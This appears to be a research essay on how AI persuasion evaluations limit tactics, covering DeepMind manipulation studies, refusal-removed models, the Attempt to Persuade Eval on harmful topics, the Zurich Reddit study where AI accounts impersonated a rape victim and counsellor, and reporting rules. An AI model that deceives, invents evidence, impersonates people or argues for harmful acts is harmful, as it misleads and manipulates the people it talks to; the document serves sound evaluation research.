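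The results were different for health, where explicit steering raised the rate of switching sides by about 14 points, with a range of roughly 8 to 21. The milder version was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions, making it less engaging. Participants did rate the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than in the other domains.

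The materials suggest another explanation. The supplements didn't exist, so a model that couldn't invent anything had little to say about them beyond a short product description. People in the control group read enthusiastic reviews from an invented focus group, such as a user's claim to have fallen asleep in 15 minutes. Unless its prompt supplied similar testimonials, the milder version was compared against made-up evidence but wasn't allowed to make up its own. As in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a truthfulness rule may reduce persuasiveness most where the model has few true arguments to use.

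### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and US samples differed significantly from each other on only five of the twelve outcomes. In the policy and health tasks, Indian participants were more likely to take an action such as signing a petition or giving up bonus money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

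Akbulut and colleagues conclude that manipulation results from one region may not apply in another. This is sensible, but the country comparisons don't establish it, because they appear to combine people who talked to the model with people who only read cards. If Indian participants were more willing to donate in every condition, the country rates would differ even if the model had the same effect everywhere. The policies, funds and bonus amounts also varied by country. A better test would measure the model's advantage over the cards within each country, then compare those advantages across countries.

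### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

One explanation is that adding up all eight cues can hide opposite associations. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning others and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. None of the cues was significantly associated with behaviour.

These are correlations within conversations, so they may partly reflect existing resistance, as may the link between guilt and lower donations in Petrova and colleagues' data. Cues may also take up space the model would otherwise use for arguments, and a model that argues well without cues has less to gain from them.

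The evidence on whether frequency predicts success is narrower than the paper's overall conclusion suggests. The researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments, because they had validated the judge only on that subject. They don't know how often the model manipulated people in finance or health, where the significant differences between the two steering conditions occurred. Frequency may predict success better there.

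Even so, the policy results are a good reason not to treat a permissive score as a maximum. Fear and guilt were among the three cues the model used most, and both were associated with less belief change. If these cues made the model less persuasive, telling it to avoid them could raise the score. Even if they didn't, the score reflects only the tactics the model chose under one prompt.

Google DeepMind recognises this general problem in its framework, warning that other actors may work much harder to draw out a capability than it does when assessing risk. It therefore proposes to be conservative in its evaluations. For manipulation, that could mean searching for the most effective prompt, as in the *Levers* experiments.

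### Tactics out of bounds and protections for participants

Akbulut and colleagues also limited explicit steering in the human studies. They say that in simulated conversations they could prompt the model to act more adversarially "than was acceptable in human studies", but they don't say which tactics or instructions were unacceptable. In the simulations, 64.5% of responses under explicit steering contained a manipulative cue, about twice the rate with real participants. The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated users behave, but harsher prompts could also have contributed.

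The researchers are clearer about the harms they avoided. They invented the charities, funds and supplements, and participants made no actual investments. An ethics committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the research. Afterwards, participants watched a debriefing video, read an explanation and had to complete a quiz to check that they understood it.

The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't find out that the charities were fictitious. This may have made participants easier to persuade, because they also couldn't check the model's claims, as someone making a real investment could. The scores are therefore lower bounds only for people who can't look anything up during the conversation.

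Akbulut and colleagues tested only text and left highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people for future work. King says that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test more sensitive subjects ethically, including deeply held personal beliefs. People might be more open to influence on those subjects, so the present scores can't be assumed to apply to them.

### How the two accounts compare

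| Detail | Gemini 3 Pro safety report | Akbulut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Use of manipulative tactics | Optional in the adversarial condition | Prompted under explicit steering, not under non-explicit steering |
| Which tactics | Only a reference to an earlier paper | Definitions of the eight cues they counted |
| False claims | Not stated | Ban on invention and deception under non-explicit steering; not stated for explicit steering |
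| Wording of the prompts | Not given | Not given in the paper |
| Safety training of the tested model | Not stated | Mentioned as a possible cause of the health results |
| Limits for participants' safety | Ethics approval | Ethics approval, debriefing and a ceiling on adversarial prompting |

The paper is much more useful for judging tactic restrictions than the safety report, which gives a single adversarial score. Akbulut and colleagues ran two steering conditions, so readers can see how much the score changes with the instructions. They also printed the full text of the control cards, which shows that the health cards contained invented reviews.

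The most important detail still missing is the wording of the prompts. King says that Google DeepMind is releasing all the materials needed to run the human studies with the same method. A complete release would have to include the steering prompts, which could show whether explicit steering allowed lies. But a reader of the safety report would have to know about the later release, and would still have to assume that the prompts were the same.

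### Later Gemini models

The Gemini 3.1 Pro card, from February 2026, covers manipulation in a single table entry. Google DeepMind tested the model in Deep Think mode and found that it beat the non-AI baseline on belief change and stayed below the alert threshold. The card doesn't describe the instructions or tactics the model was given, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro safety report for more about its evaluations. That suggests the test used the same adversarial condition, but Google DeepMind doesn't confirm it.

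Google DeepMind also changed how it worded the result. In the earlier report's summary table, it said there was no significant uplift over previous models, while in the card it said the maximum odds ratio was the same. These claims differ because a maximum reflects only the measure with the largest effect, so two models can share a maximum of 3.6 while one is more persuasive on every other measure. The single figure also gives no information about petitions or donations, which were part of the original experiment.

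Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, which covers a smaller model, refers to the evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro in its frontier safety assessment. A reader looking for the tactics behind that assessment would have to go from the Flash-Lite page to the 3.1 Pro card and then to the 2025 safety report, which doesn't list them. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety* still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. That list predates Gemini 4 Argon, so it doesn't show how Google tested the newer model or what Google has disclosed about the tactics allowed.

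## Limits set by refusals and ethics review

Even a full release of Google DeepMind's prompts wouldn't reveal every limit on the tactics in its tests. Safety training can still stop a model from using some tactics, and an ethics committee may have excluded others before anyone wrote the prompt.

### Unwilling or unable

Suppose a model tries to persuade people in a share *c* of its conversations. Let *e* be its average effect when it tries and *d* its average effect when it doesn't. The overall score is then

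s = c·e + (1 − c)·d

A model that tries to persuade in every conversation and moves opinion by 4 points gets the same score as one that tries in only a fifth of its conversations, moves opinion by 20 points in those and has no effect in the rest. Both score 4. Anyone who got past the second model's refusals would have a persuader five times as strong as its score indicates.

GPT-5.2 is an example of a reluctant model. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told it to promote the theories and allowed it to invent evidence. It tried in only 21.4% of conversations, compared with 88% to 97% for the other three models, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points on average. It explicitly refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory it was told to promote in another 62.5%. A tester who counted only explicit refusals would have concluded that GPT-5.2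 complied about 84% of the time. OpenAI relied on a lack of refusals when it excluded the pre-mitigation version of deep research from its persuasion tests.

GPT-5.2 moved people 14 points in the direction it mostly argued for, so its negative score doesn't show that it is bad at persuasion. The two averages aren't enough to work out how well it could promote a conspiracy theory if it were willing. If belief fell by 18 points in the conversations where GPT-5.2 didn't try, belief must have risen by about 1 point where it did. If the fall was 25 points, the rise was about 26, which would be larger than for any other model in the experiment. Even a separate average for the conversations in which it tried wouldn't be enough, because GPT-5.2 may have argued mainly for theories with some truth in them.

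The −14.0 figure fairly describes what happens when someone types this kind of prompt into the released product. It is a poor guide to worst-case capability, because a determined user might find another prompt or train the model not to refuse.

### Testing with the refusals removed

Testers can use a helpful-only model to distinguish unwillingness from inability. They run it and the released model on the same task, with the same prompt and audience. The difference between the scores estimates how much refusals lower the released model's score, and the helpful-only score is the better estimate of ability.

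The first two conspiracy experiments come close to this design, but Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups of participants separately. GPT-4o without refusals raised belief by only 1.7 points more than the standard version (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9).

The extra training changed more than the refusals. The altered model wrote about 820 words per conversation, compared with 1,250 for the standard one. It also made more false claims, even when debunking, which neither version had much reason to refuse. If such training makes a model worse at arguing, a helpful-only test will understate the model's ability. The loss was probably small here, because the two versions made almost the same number of checkable claims.

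### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to measure willingness to persuade on more dangerous subjects. Several of the researchers work at FAR.AI, which also trained the GPT-4o version without refusals. The paper defines a persuasion attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. An attempt counts whether or not it succeeds, so APE measures propensity.

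In a conversation between two models, the model under test is told to persuade the user of a statement. The other model plays the user, whose belief in the statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model, the evaluator, judges whether the tested model's latest message attempts to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals. Some responses are neither refusals nor attempts to persuade. For example, one model was supposed to promote a crime but described how police investigate it.

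APE covers 600 statements, with 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts the researchers call "non-controversially harmful", such as kidnapping. The simulated person doesn't need to change their mind realistically, because the evaluator judges only what the persuader writes. This avoids the main weakness of MakeMePay, where the score depends on how readily GPT-4o gives money.

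The evaluator can still misjudge a message. When Costello and colleagues used the same method to check compliance, its results matched those of human coders 84% of the time, about as often as the coders agreed with one another.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, August 2025) reported that every model tested would argue for harmless statements. When asked to argue for harmful acts, GPT-4o refused between 10% and 40% of the time, while a version with its safeguards trained away almost never refused. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade around 30% of the time.

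The GPT-4o results help to explain the conspiracy experiments. The standard model hardly ever refused to promote a conspiracy theory, so the extra training had few refusals to remove. Removing refusals could matter a great deal in a test about violence. Developers who want to show that safety training isn't lowering a score would have to show this for the specific subject of the test.

### What changed by February 2026

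*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone to commit harmful acts. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control, which earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to encourage mass murder and human trafficking. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion in 35% of the harmful cases.

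Gemini 3 Pro's result depended heavily on how much reasoning it was set to do before answering. It made an attempt on about 90% of the harmful topics with low reasoning and about 25% with high reasoning. The wording of the prompt mattered less. When the researchers removed two sentences, one describing the task as a research study and the other urging the model to try its hardest, the rate was 75%.

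All three models are now out of date, but the results matter for comparing persuasion scores over time. If one company's models become more reluctant and another's more compliant, their scores could diverge without any change in persuasive skill.

Kowal and colleagues also think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the odds of belief change roughly doubled on average from the older model to the newer one, but the estimates were too uncertain for the difference to be statistically significant. It is still reasonable to consider an improvement the most likely explanation. If the improvement is real, greater willingness to persuade could account for some of it.

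A product name is often too vague to identify the model tested. Kowal and colleagues found that attempt rates on harmful topics varied widely between successive releases of Gemini Pro. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were still collecting data for the conspiracy experiments, so the published "Gemini 3 Pro" score combines two models. The researchers disclosed the change, so readers can treat the score with caution.

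To interpret a low persuasion score, readers need to know the model's dated version, its reasoning setting, and whether it was the released product or a helpful-only model. They also need to know how often the model tried to persuade, refused or did something else, and how each kind of conversation was counted in the average. Reports that use a helpful-only model should explain how the developer removed the refusals and how many remained.

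### Why ethics boards limit deception

APE uses no human targets because, as Kowal and colleagues say, nobody can ethically test how well a model persuades people towards something like terrorism. For such topics, there are attempt rates but no measured effects on human beliefs.

Milder deception also conflicts with informed consent. Under the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people, participants must receive the relevant information, understand it and agree without undue pressure. Trott summarises these requirements in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*. Someone who is about to hear invented evidence can't receive all the relevant information, because a full warning would identify the lies.

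The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for debriefing participants. The American Psychological Association's ethics code permits deception only when the value of the study justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. It prohibits deceiving people about research likely to cause severe emotional distress. Researchers must also explain the deception by the end of data collection and let participants withdraw their data.

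The conspiracy experiments show that these rules allow some lies. An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classed the studies as exempt. The consent form warned people that the information might be inaccurate, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Before the corrective conversation, those who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory also had to acknowledge that they had probably been exposed to false claims.

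These protections also affect what the scores mean. The warning may have made participants more sceptical than a fraud victim would be, but Costello and colleagues had no unwarned group for comparison. Because the researchers corrected the false claims soon afterwards, these experiments also can't show how long the effect of those claims would last. To find out, the researchers would have to leave people believing them for weeks, which is the harm that debriefing is meant to prevent. Researchers can more easily justify a delayed follow-up when the persuasion was honest, so lasting effects will tend to be better documented for honest persuasion than for lies.

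### What an approval statement leaves out

Papers usually report ethics review in a sentence or two, naming the committee and stating that it approved or exempted the study. Costello and colleagues also describe the consent form and explain that they used mock social media posts because of ethical concerns. They don't say whether they or the committee excluded any persuasive tactics from the prompts. Akbulut and colleagues don't name the tactics above their ethical ceiling.

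Some papers don't mention ethics review. Retraction Watch, in *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of the Reddit-based papers examined included a term such as "institutional review board". Much Reddit research analyses existing posts, so the figure is a poor guide to persuasion experiments. Even when a paper names its committee, readers may learn nothing about tactics, because "approved" doesn't show what the researchers proposed or what the committee asked them to change.

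### The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers shows that the tactics people encounter can differ greatly from those an ethics review approved. The researchers used AI accounts to argue with members of ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose posts OpenAI had used for its own persuasion test. The members didn't know they were in a study.

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* gives the university's account. In April 2024, an ethics committee received a proposal for four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", one of which would use AI agents in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This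 advice wasn't binding. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) reports that the university said the committee had no power to reject a study.

The researchers nevertheless wrote in their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that the committee had approved the study. Many readers would take that to mean the committee could have stopped it.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply:

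- A generic reply used only the text of the post.
- A personalised reply also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history.
- A "community aligned" reply came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds in the past.

For each post, the system generated 16 possible replies and a model chose the best. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the models included the false claim that Reddit users had given informed consent. This misrepresentation of an ethics requirement may have made the models less likely to refuse, removing a restriction on what they would write.

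In a post titled *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the forum's moderators listed accounts that had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. The researchers mention none of these identities in their draft. The draft looks detailed because it describes the data and models behind each kind of reply, but it omits the impersonation that caused much of the outrage.

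The moderators also say the researchers had authorisation for arguments based on values, but switched during the study to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without first consulting the committee. If so, even someone who had read the approved proposal would have been wrong about which tactics the researchers were using.

### What the draft results can support

On ChangeMyView, users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. According to the draft, personalised replies received one 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), generic replies 17% (12% to 23%) and community-aligned replies 9% (5% to 14%). Comments by ordinary users received one 3% of the time.

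The comparison with human users is weak evidence of greater persuasive skill. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and each AI reply had been selected from 16 candidates. The researchers also excluded deleted posts, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If people deleted posts for reasons related to the replies, the rates could be misleading.

The draft contains little evidence that personal data made the replies more persuasive. The personalised replies led the generic ones by about 1 percentage point, and if the three groups were about equal in size, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly −7 to +10 points. The effect of the invented identities is unknown, because the researchers didn't compare replies with and without them. The 18% figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of impersonation, and the gap between 18% and 3% doesn't measure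 what researchers lose by following ethics rules.

### How the case ended

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over. The moderators complained to the university and told the community in April. The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would review future studies more strictly. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the university also judged the risks minimal and the insights important, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit removed the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

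The researchers' main defence was that the test would be realistic only if people didn't know about the AI. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied the same forum using downloaded posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed. OpenAI's test was safer, but it didn't measure whether the original posters changed their minds, which was what the researchers wanted to know. The researchers still should have asked the moderators, who say they would have refused.

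In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says researchers may go without participants' consent only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is valuable enough to justify it. She says participants must also learn what happened as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. She would have required the moderators' permission for the Reddit study, and thinks posing as a trauma therapist would probably have meant the study was no longer low-risk.

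Hurst admits that, as a reviewer, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. A committee can exclude only the tactics it thinks of, and a model that writes freely may use others. An approved protocol is therefore weak evidence of which tactics a model used. Someone has to read the messages and report the tactics in them, and in the Zurich study it was the moderators who did so publicly.

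### Evidence from real misuse

Criminals can use invented identities without approval from an ethics committee. In an August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic described North Korean operatives who had used Claude to create false professional backgrounds and get remote jobs at American technology companies. The report also covered a chat bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped people write emotionally convincing messages for romance scams. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier cases, including the use of GPT-4o-mini to send mass spam and a tool called FraudGPT that helped scammers.

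These cases show that people already use AI to impersonate others and feign intimacy. A persuasion trial that excludes these tactics, even for good reasons, therefore omits part of the real threat.

Attackers' use of a tactic doesn't show that it is the most persuasive one, because they also consider access, cost and the risk of being caught. North Korean workers seeking jobs at American companies needed false identities because sanctions would have kept the companies from hiring them under their own names. A spammer may choose a weak message because it costs almost nothing to send.

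Reports of real scams don't provide enough information to calculate an effect size, because investigators rarely know about the people who ignored the message. Fifty known victims could be half of 100 people contacted or 0.05% of 100,000. The reports also lack a control group to show how many victims would have fallen for the same scam if a person had written it. Companies report the operations they detect, which may be the clumsier ones. The romance scam bot's 10,000 users indicate demand for the tool, but nobody knows how many of their targets believed the messages.

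## What existing reporting standards require

Readers learn about refusals, ethics exclusions and prompt rules only if authors report them. Developers' safety frameworks, public laws and codes, and scientific guidelines all set reporting rules, but none of the main ones explicitly requires a list of the tactics that testers barred. Some would still reveal part of this information, because they require authors to share the prompt or explain how they elicited the model's abilities.

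### Developers' own frameworks

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, which is a developer's plan for keeping the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, now in its second version (April 2025), has the most demanding elicitation rule of the three best-known policies. As Samadi summarises it, OpenAI's tests should approximate everything an adversary in the relevant scenario could extract from the model. OpenAI therefore uses high-capability settings, the best available supporting software and, where necessary, a model version with almost no safety refusals. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes another provision, that OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation"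 as a lower bound.

A persuasion test that allows only truthful claims would fall well short of that rule, because a fraudster can also make false ones. But the rule covers only the risks OpenAI tracks, and persuasion hasn't been one of them since 2025.

The publication rule is looser, committing OpenAI to publish the scope of its testing, its results for each tracked risk and its reasons for going ahead with major releases. Either a list of barred tactics or just a list of test names would fit under "scope". According to Samadi, staff compile the results and any observations that affect their interpretation in a report for OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. A note that the model had to stay truthful would belong in that report, which the public doesn't see.

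These provisions may soon change. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited two developments, the Hugging Face incident and a new model's hacking ability, so there is little reason to expect the new version to cover persuasion again.

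Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers manipulation through its exploratory capability level. In late July, the latest version on Google DeepMind's list was 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. In its evaluations, the company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". These are mostly technical aids, such as extra software and more computing time. A prompt that permits deception might count as an augmentation, but the framework doesn't require one. The passage doesn't mention refusals.

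Google DeepMind's disclosure rule applies only if a model reaches a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company then aims to share relevant information, which may include the design of its evaluations, with government authorities. A model that scores low triggers no disclosure under this rule. The rule is therefore poorly suited to tactic limits, because they can lower scores, and low scores are the ones readers are most likely to mistake for a lack of ability.

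Under the framework, a later version of a model needs a new full assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety case. Otherwise, Google DeepMind can keep relying on the earlier result, even if that result came from a test with unreported limits on tactics.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, has capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not persuasion. The policy relies on Risk Reports, which according to Samadi should explain the threats considered, the evidence about the model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic concedes that it can't specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold, and promises a strong argument for safety instead.

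That approach could work well for tactic restrictions. Anyone who cites a low persuasion score as evidence that a model is safe would have to explain why the barred tactics don't matter. But Anthropic has to make this argument only for the risks its policy covers, so it doesn't have to make it for a persuasion result in one of its system cards.

### Manipulation in the European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary tool that helps companies meet their binding obligations under the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

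The Code defines that risk as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Because the definition includes deception, a test that restricts the model to truthful claims leaves out part of what signatories must assess. The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, which covers more than lying. A model that misleads people with carefully chosen facts would meet that definition while obeying a rule against false claims.

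Signatories must "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", meaning the risk that their tests fail to draw out what the model can do. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their own risk scenarios. A propagandist can tell a model to invent a scandal, so a company that tested only truthful persuasion would struggle to show that it had met this requirement.

A company might reply that the Code's examples of elicitation, such as fine-tuning, tools and prompt engineering, don't require lying, and that an ethics committee wouldn't approve the harsher prompts. The ethical objection is reasonable for tests on people, but the Code also accepts simulations. A company could run a truthful-only test on people and a permissive one on simulated targets, then report which conclusions each can and can't support.

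The Code comes closest to mentioning tactic restrictions in its rules on refusals. Evaluation teams must get adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and enough engineering support to find refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Read literally, these rules cover only part of the problem, because GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theories instead of openly refusing to promote them.

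How strong the required elicitation is also depends on which misusers a company considers. A scenario about a relentless but honest campaign requires weaker elicitation than one about false identities. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at its third meeting, the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios. The outcome of such discussions may affect persuasion tests more than the general wording on elicitation does.

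The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation requirement with the methods eight developers report using. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists adjustments to computing time in tests of hacking and weapons-related abilities. Those methods are fairly easy to carry over between technical tasks, but giving a model more computing time doesn't specify whether it is allowed to lie to someone.

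### Risk tiers and safety margins

For each of the four specified risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its framework under the Code, has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the first requirement. OpenAI says it estimates probability and severity for the other three risks but is still developing an approach for manipulation.

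The full framework that OpenAI gives the regulator may contain more. But if a company has no tier for manipulation, better elicitation cannot raise a score past a threshold, so the company has less reason to try it.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for possible under-elicitation. A company that barred deception from its tests has a specific reason to widen the margin. The Code doesn't give a formula, and the experimental evidence doesn't provide one either, because the loss of persuasiveness from a truthfulness rule varied so much with the position the model argued for.

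### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Signatories to the Code must normally send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, by the time they put a model on the market. The report covers how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and "how the model was elicited". An honest account of elicitation would include the main tactic rules, although the Code doesn't list them.

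The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the inputs include the persuader's instructions, the regulator can read the tactic rules directly. But Samwald and colleagues don't define "inputs", so a company might supply the conversation and leave out the instructions.

Five samples are also too few to show how reliably a model followed its instructions. Under the accuracy rule in the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o failed to argue for its assigned side in about 15% of conversations. At that rate, five random transcripts would have about a 44% chance of including no failures. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

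The Model Report must also provide "the system prompt", meaning the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. This requirement is part of the description of how the company intends the model to operate, so it refers to the system prompt of the product that people use, not the separate prompt that told the model to persuade someone in a test.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Companies must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results. A company could therefore tell the AI Office that it barred the model from making false claims in a persuasion evaluation, leave this out of the public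 summary and still comply with both rules.

Testers can defend withholding the wording of a prompt that makes a model highly manipulative, since other people could use it. But disclosing that they barred false claims would help nobody manipulate anyone, so keeping that secret is much harder to defend.

Outside researchers could also make this information public. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. Except in unusual cases, signatories can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A university team could use this access to repeat a company's persuasion test without refusals, then publish the prompt and the difference in scores. A company doesn't have to provide access if it can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an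 earlier one on the same risk.

The Code's rule on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, comes closest to requiring a statement of what a score can't show. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment "diverges from the real-world context" as one way to demonstrate external validity. A ban on deception is clearly such a divergence when the real threat is a liar. But the Code offers this documentation only as an example of good practice, and the documentation would go to the regulator.

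### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. The summaries don't have to include prompts or a list of barred tactics.

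Most persuasion tests fall outside the law because of how it defines catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition doesn't include political influence. A model that defrauded people on its own might qualify, because the crimes include theft by false pretences, but only if the losses exceeded $1 billion.

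California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban could in principle apply to a developer that presented a score from a tactic-restricted test as proof of safety. But persuasion will rarely count as a catastrophic risk under the law, so the ban is unlikely to help readers of persuasion tests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to what readers need, because it would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. For a persuasion test, that would have meant keeping the prompt. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's, which requires developers to publish frameworks and summaries. Neither state appears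 to require developers to publish the tactic limits in a persuasion test.

### What medical trials can contribute

Scientific guidelines call for more detail than the laws do, although most of them come from medicine. CONSORT is the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, and many medical journals require authors to follow it. The current version, *CONSORT 2025 Statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has a 30-item checklist. Authors must describe the intervention and the comparator "with sufficient details to allow replication", and report important changes made after the trial began and how staff actually delivered the treatment.

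This standard in effect requires disclosure of the persuader's prompt, because nobody can replicate a persuasion experiment without it. The standard also requires a full account of what the control group received. Akbulut and colleagues' invented health reviews show why that matters.

*Better Reporting of Interventions* (Hoffmann, Glasziou and colleagues, 2014) introduced TIDieR, a more detailed checklist for describing interventions. Its twelve items apply to both drug and non-drug treatments, and six carry over to an AI persuader with little change.

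| TIDieR item | In a medical trial | In a persuasion test |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Leaflets and training manuals | The full prompt, and any fact sheet or menu of tactics |
| Procedures | The steps of the treatment | Turn limits, word caps, delays, and any selection among draft replies |
| Provider | The therapist's background and training | The dated model version, its reasoning setting and its safety training |
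| Tailoring | Planned changes to suit each patient | Personal data given to the model, and what it may do with them |
| Modifications | Changes during the study | New prompt wording or a replacement model |
| Fidelity | Whether therapists kept to the plan | How often the model obeyed its rules and still tried to persuade |

The last two items would already have been useful in the conspiracy experiments. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro while the experiments were running, which counts as a modification under TIDieR. The fact-checks and attempt rates are fidelity measures, which Costello and colleagues thought to include without a medical checklist.

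Both checklists concern what the researchers did, so a paper could comply fully without disclosing every restriction on tactics. If an ethics committee removed a tactic before the study, or the model's safety training suppressed it, the prompt may not mention it. A reader could then repeat the experiment exactly without learning of the restriction.

This matters less in medicine. If a trial tests 50 mg of a drug, doctors can prescribe that dose, and the result applies to what patients will take. Someone misusing a chatbot may use tactics that the evaluation excluded. CONSORT requires authors to discuss limitations, including how far their results generalise, and a tactic restriction would fit there. But authors who think of generalising in terms of other participants or countries could easily leave it out.

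### Preregistration

Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan before they collect data. This makes it harder to choose outcomes or analyses after seeing which ones look good. For persuasion tests, a plan could also show whether the researchers dropped a permissive condition they had intended to run.

How much a preregistration plan discloses depends partly on the form used. AsPredicted, a popular one, asks how many conditions there will be and which ones, so "AI persuader versus control chatbot" is an adequate answer. Some researchers attach the prompts, but the question doesn't require them to.

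Preregistration can also make a result look more complete than it is. According to Samadi, OpenAI preregistered the thresholds behind GPT-4o's persuasion ratings. That prevented OpenAI from adjusting the thresholds to suit the result, but readers of the system card couldn't learn from the preregistration what instructions GPT-4o had received.

### A standard written for AI evaluations

STREAM is more relevant than the medical checklists because it concerns tests of dangerous AI abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological tests and is voluntary for developers.

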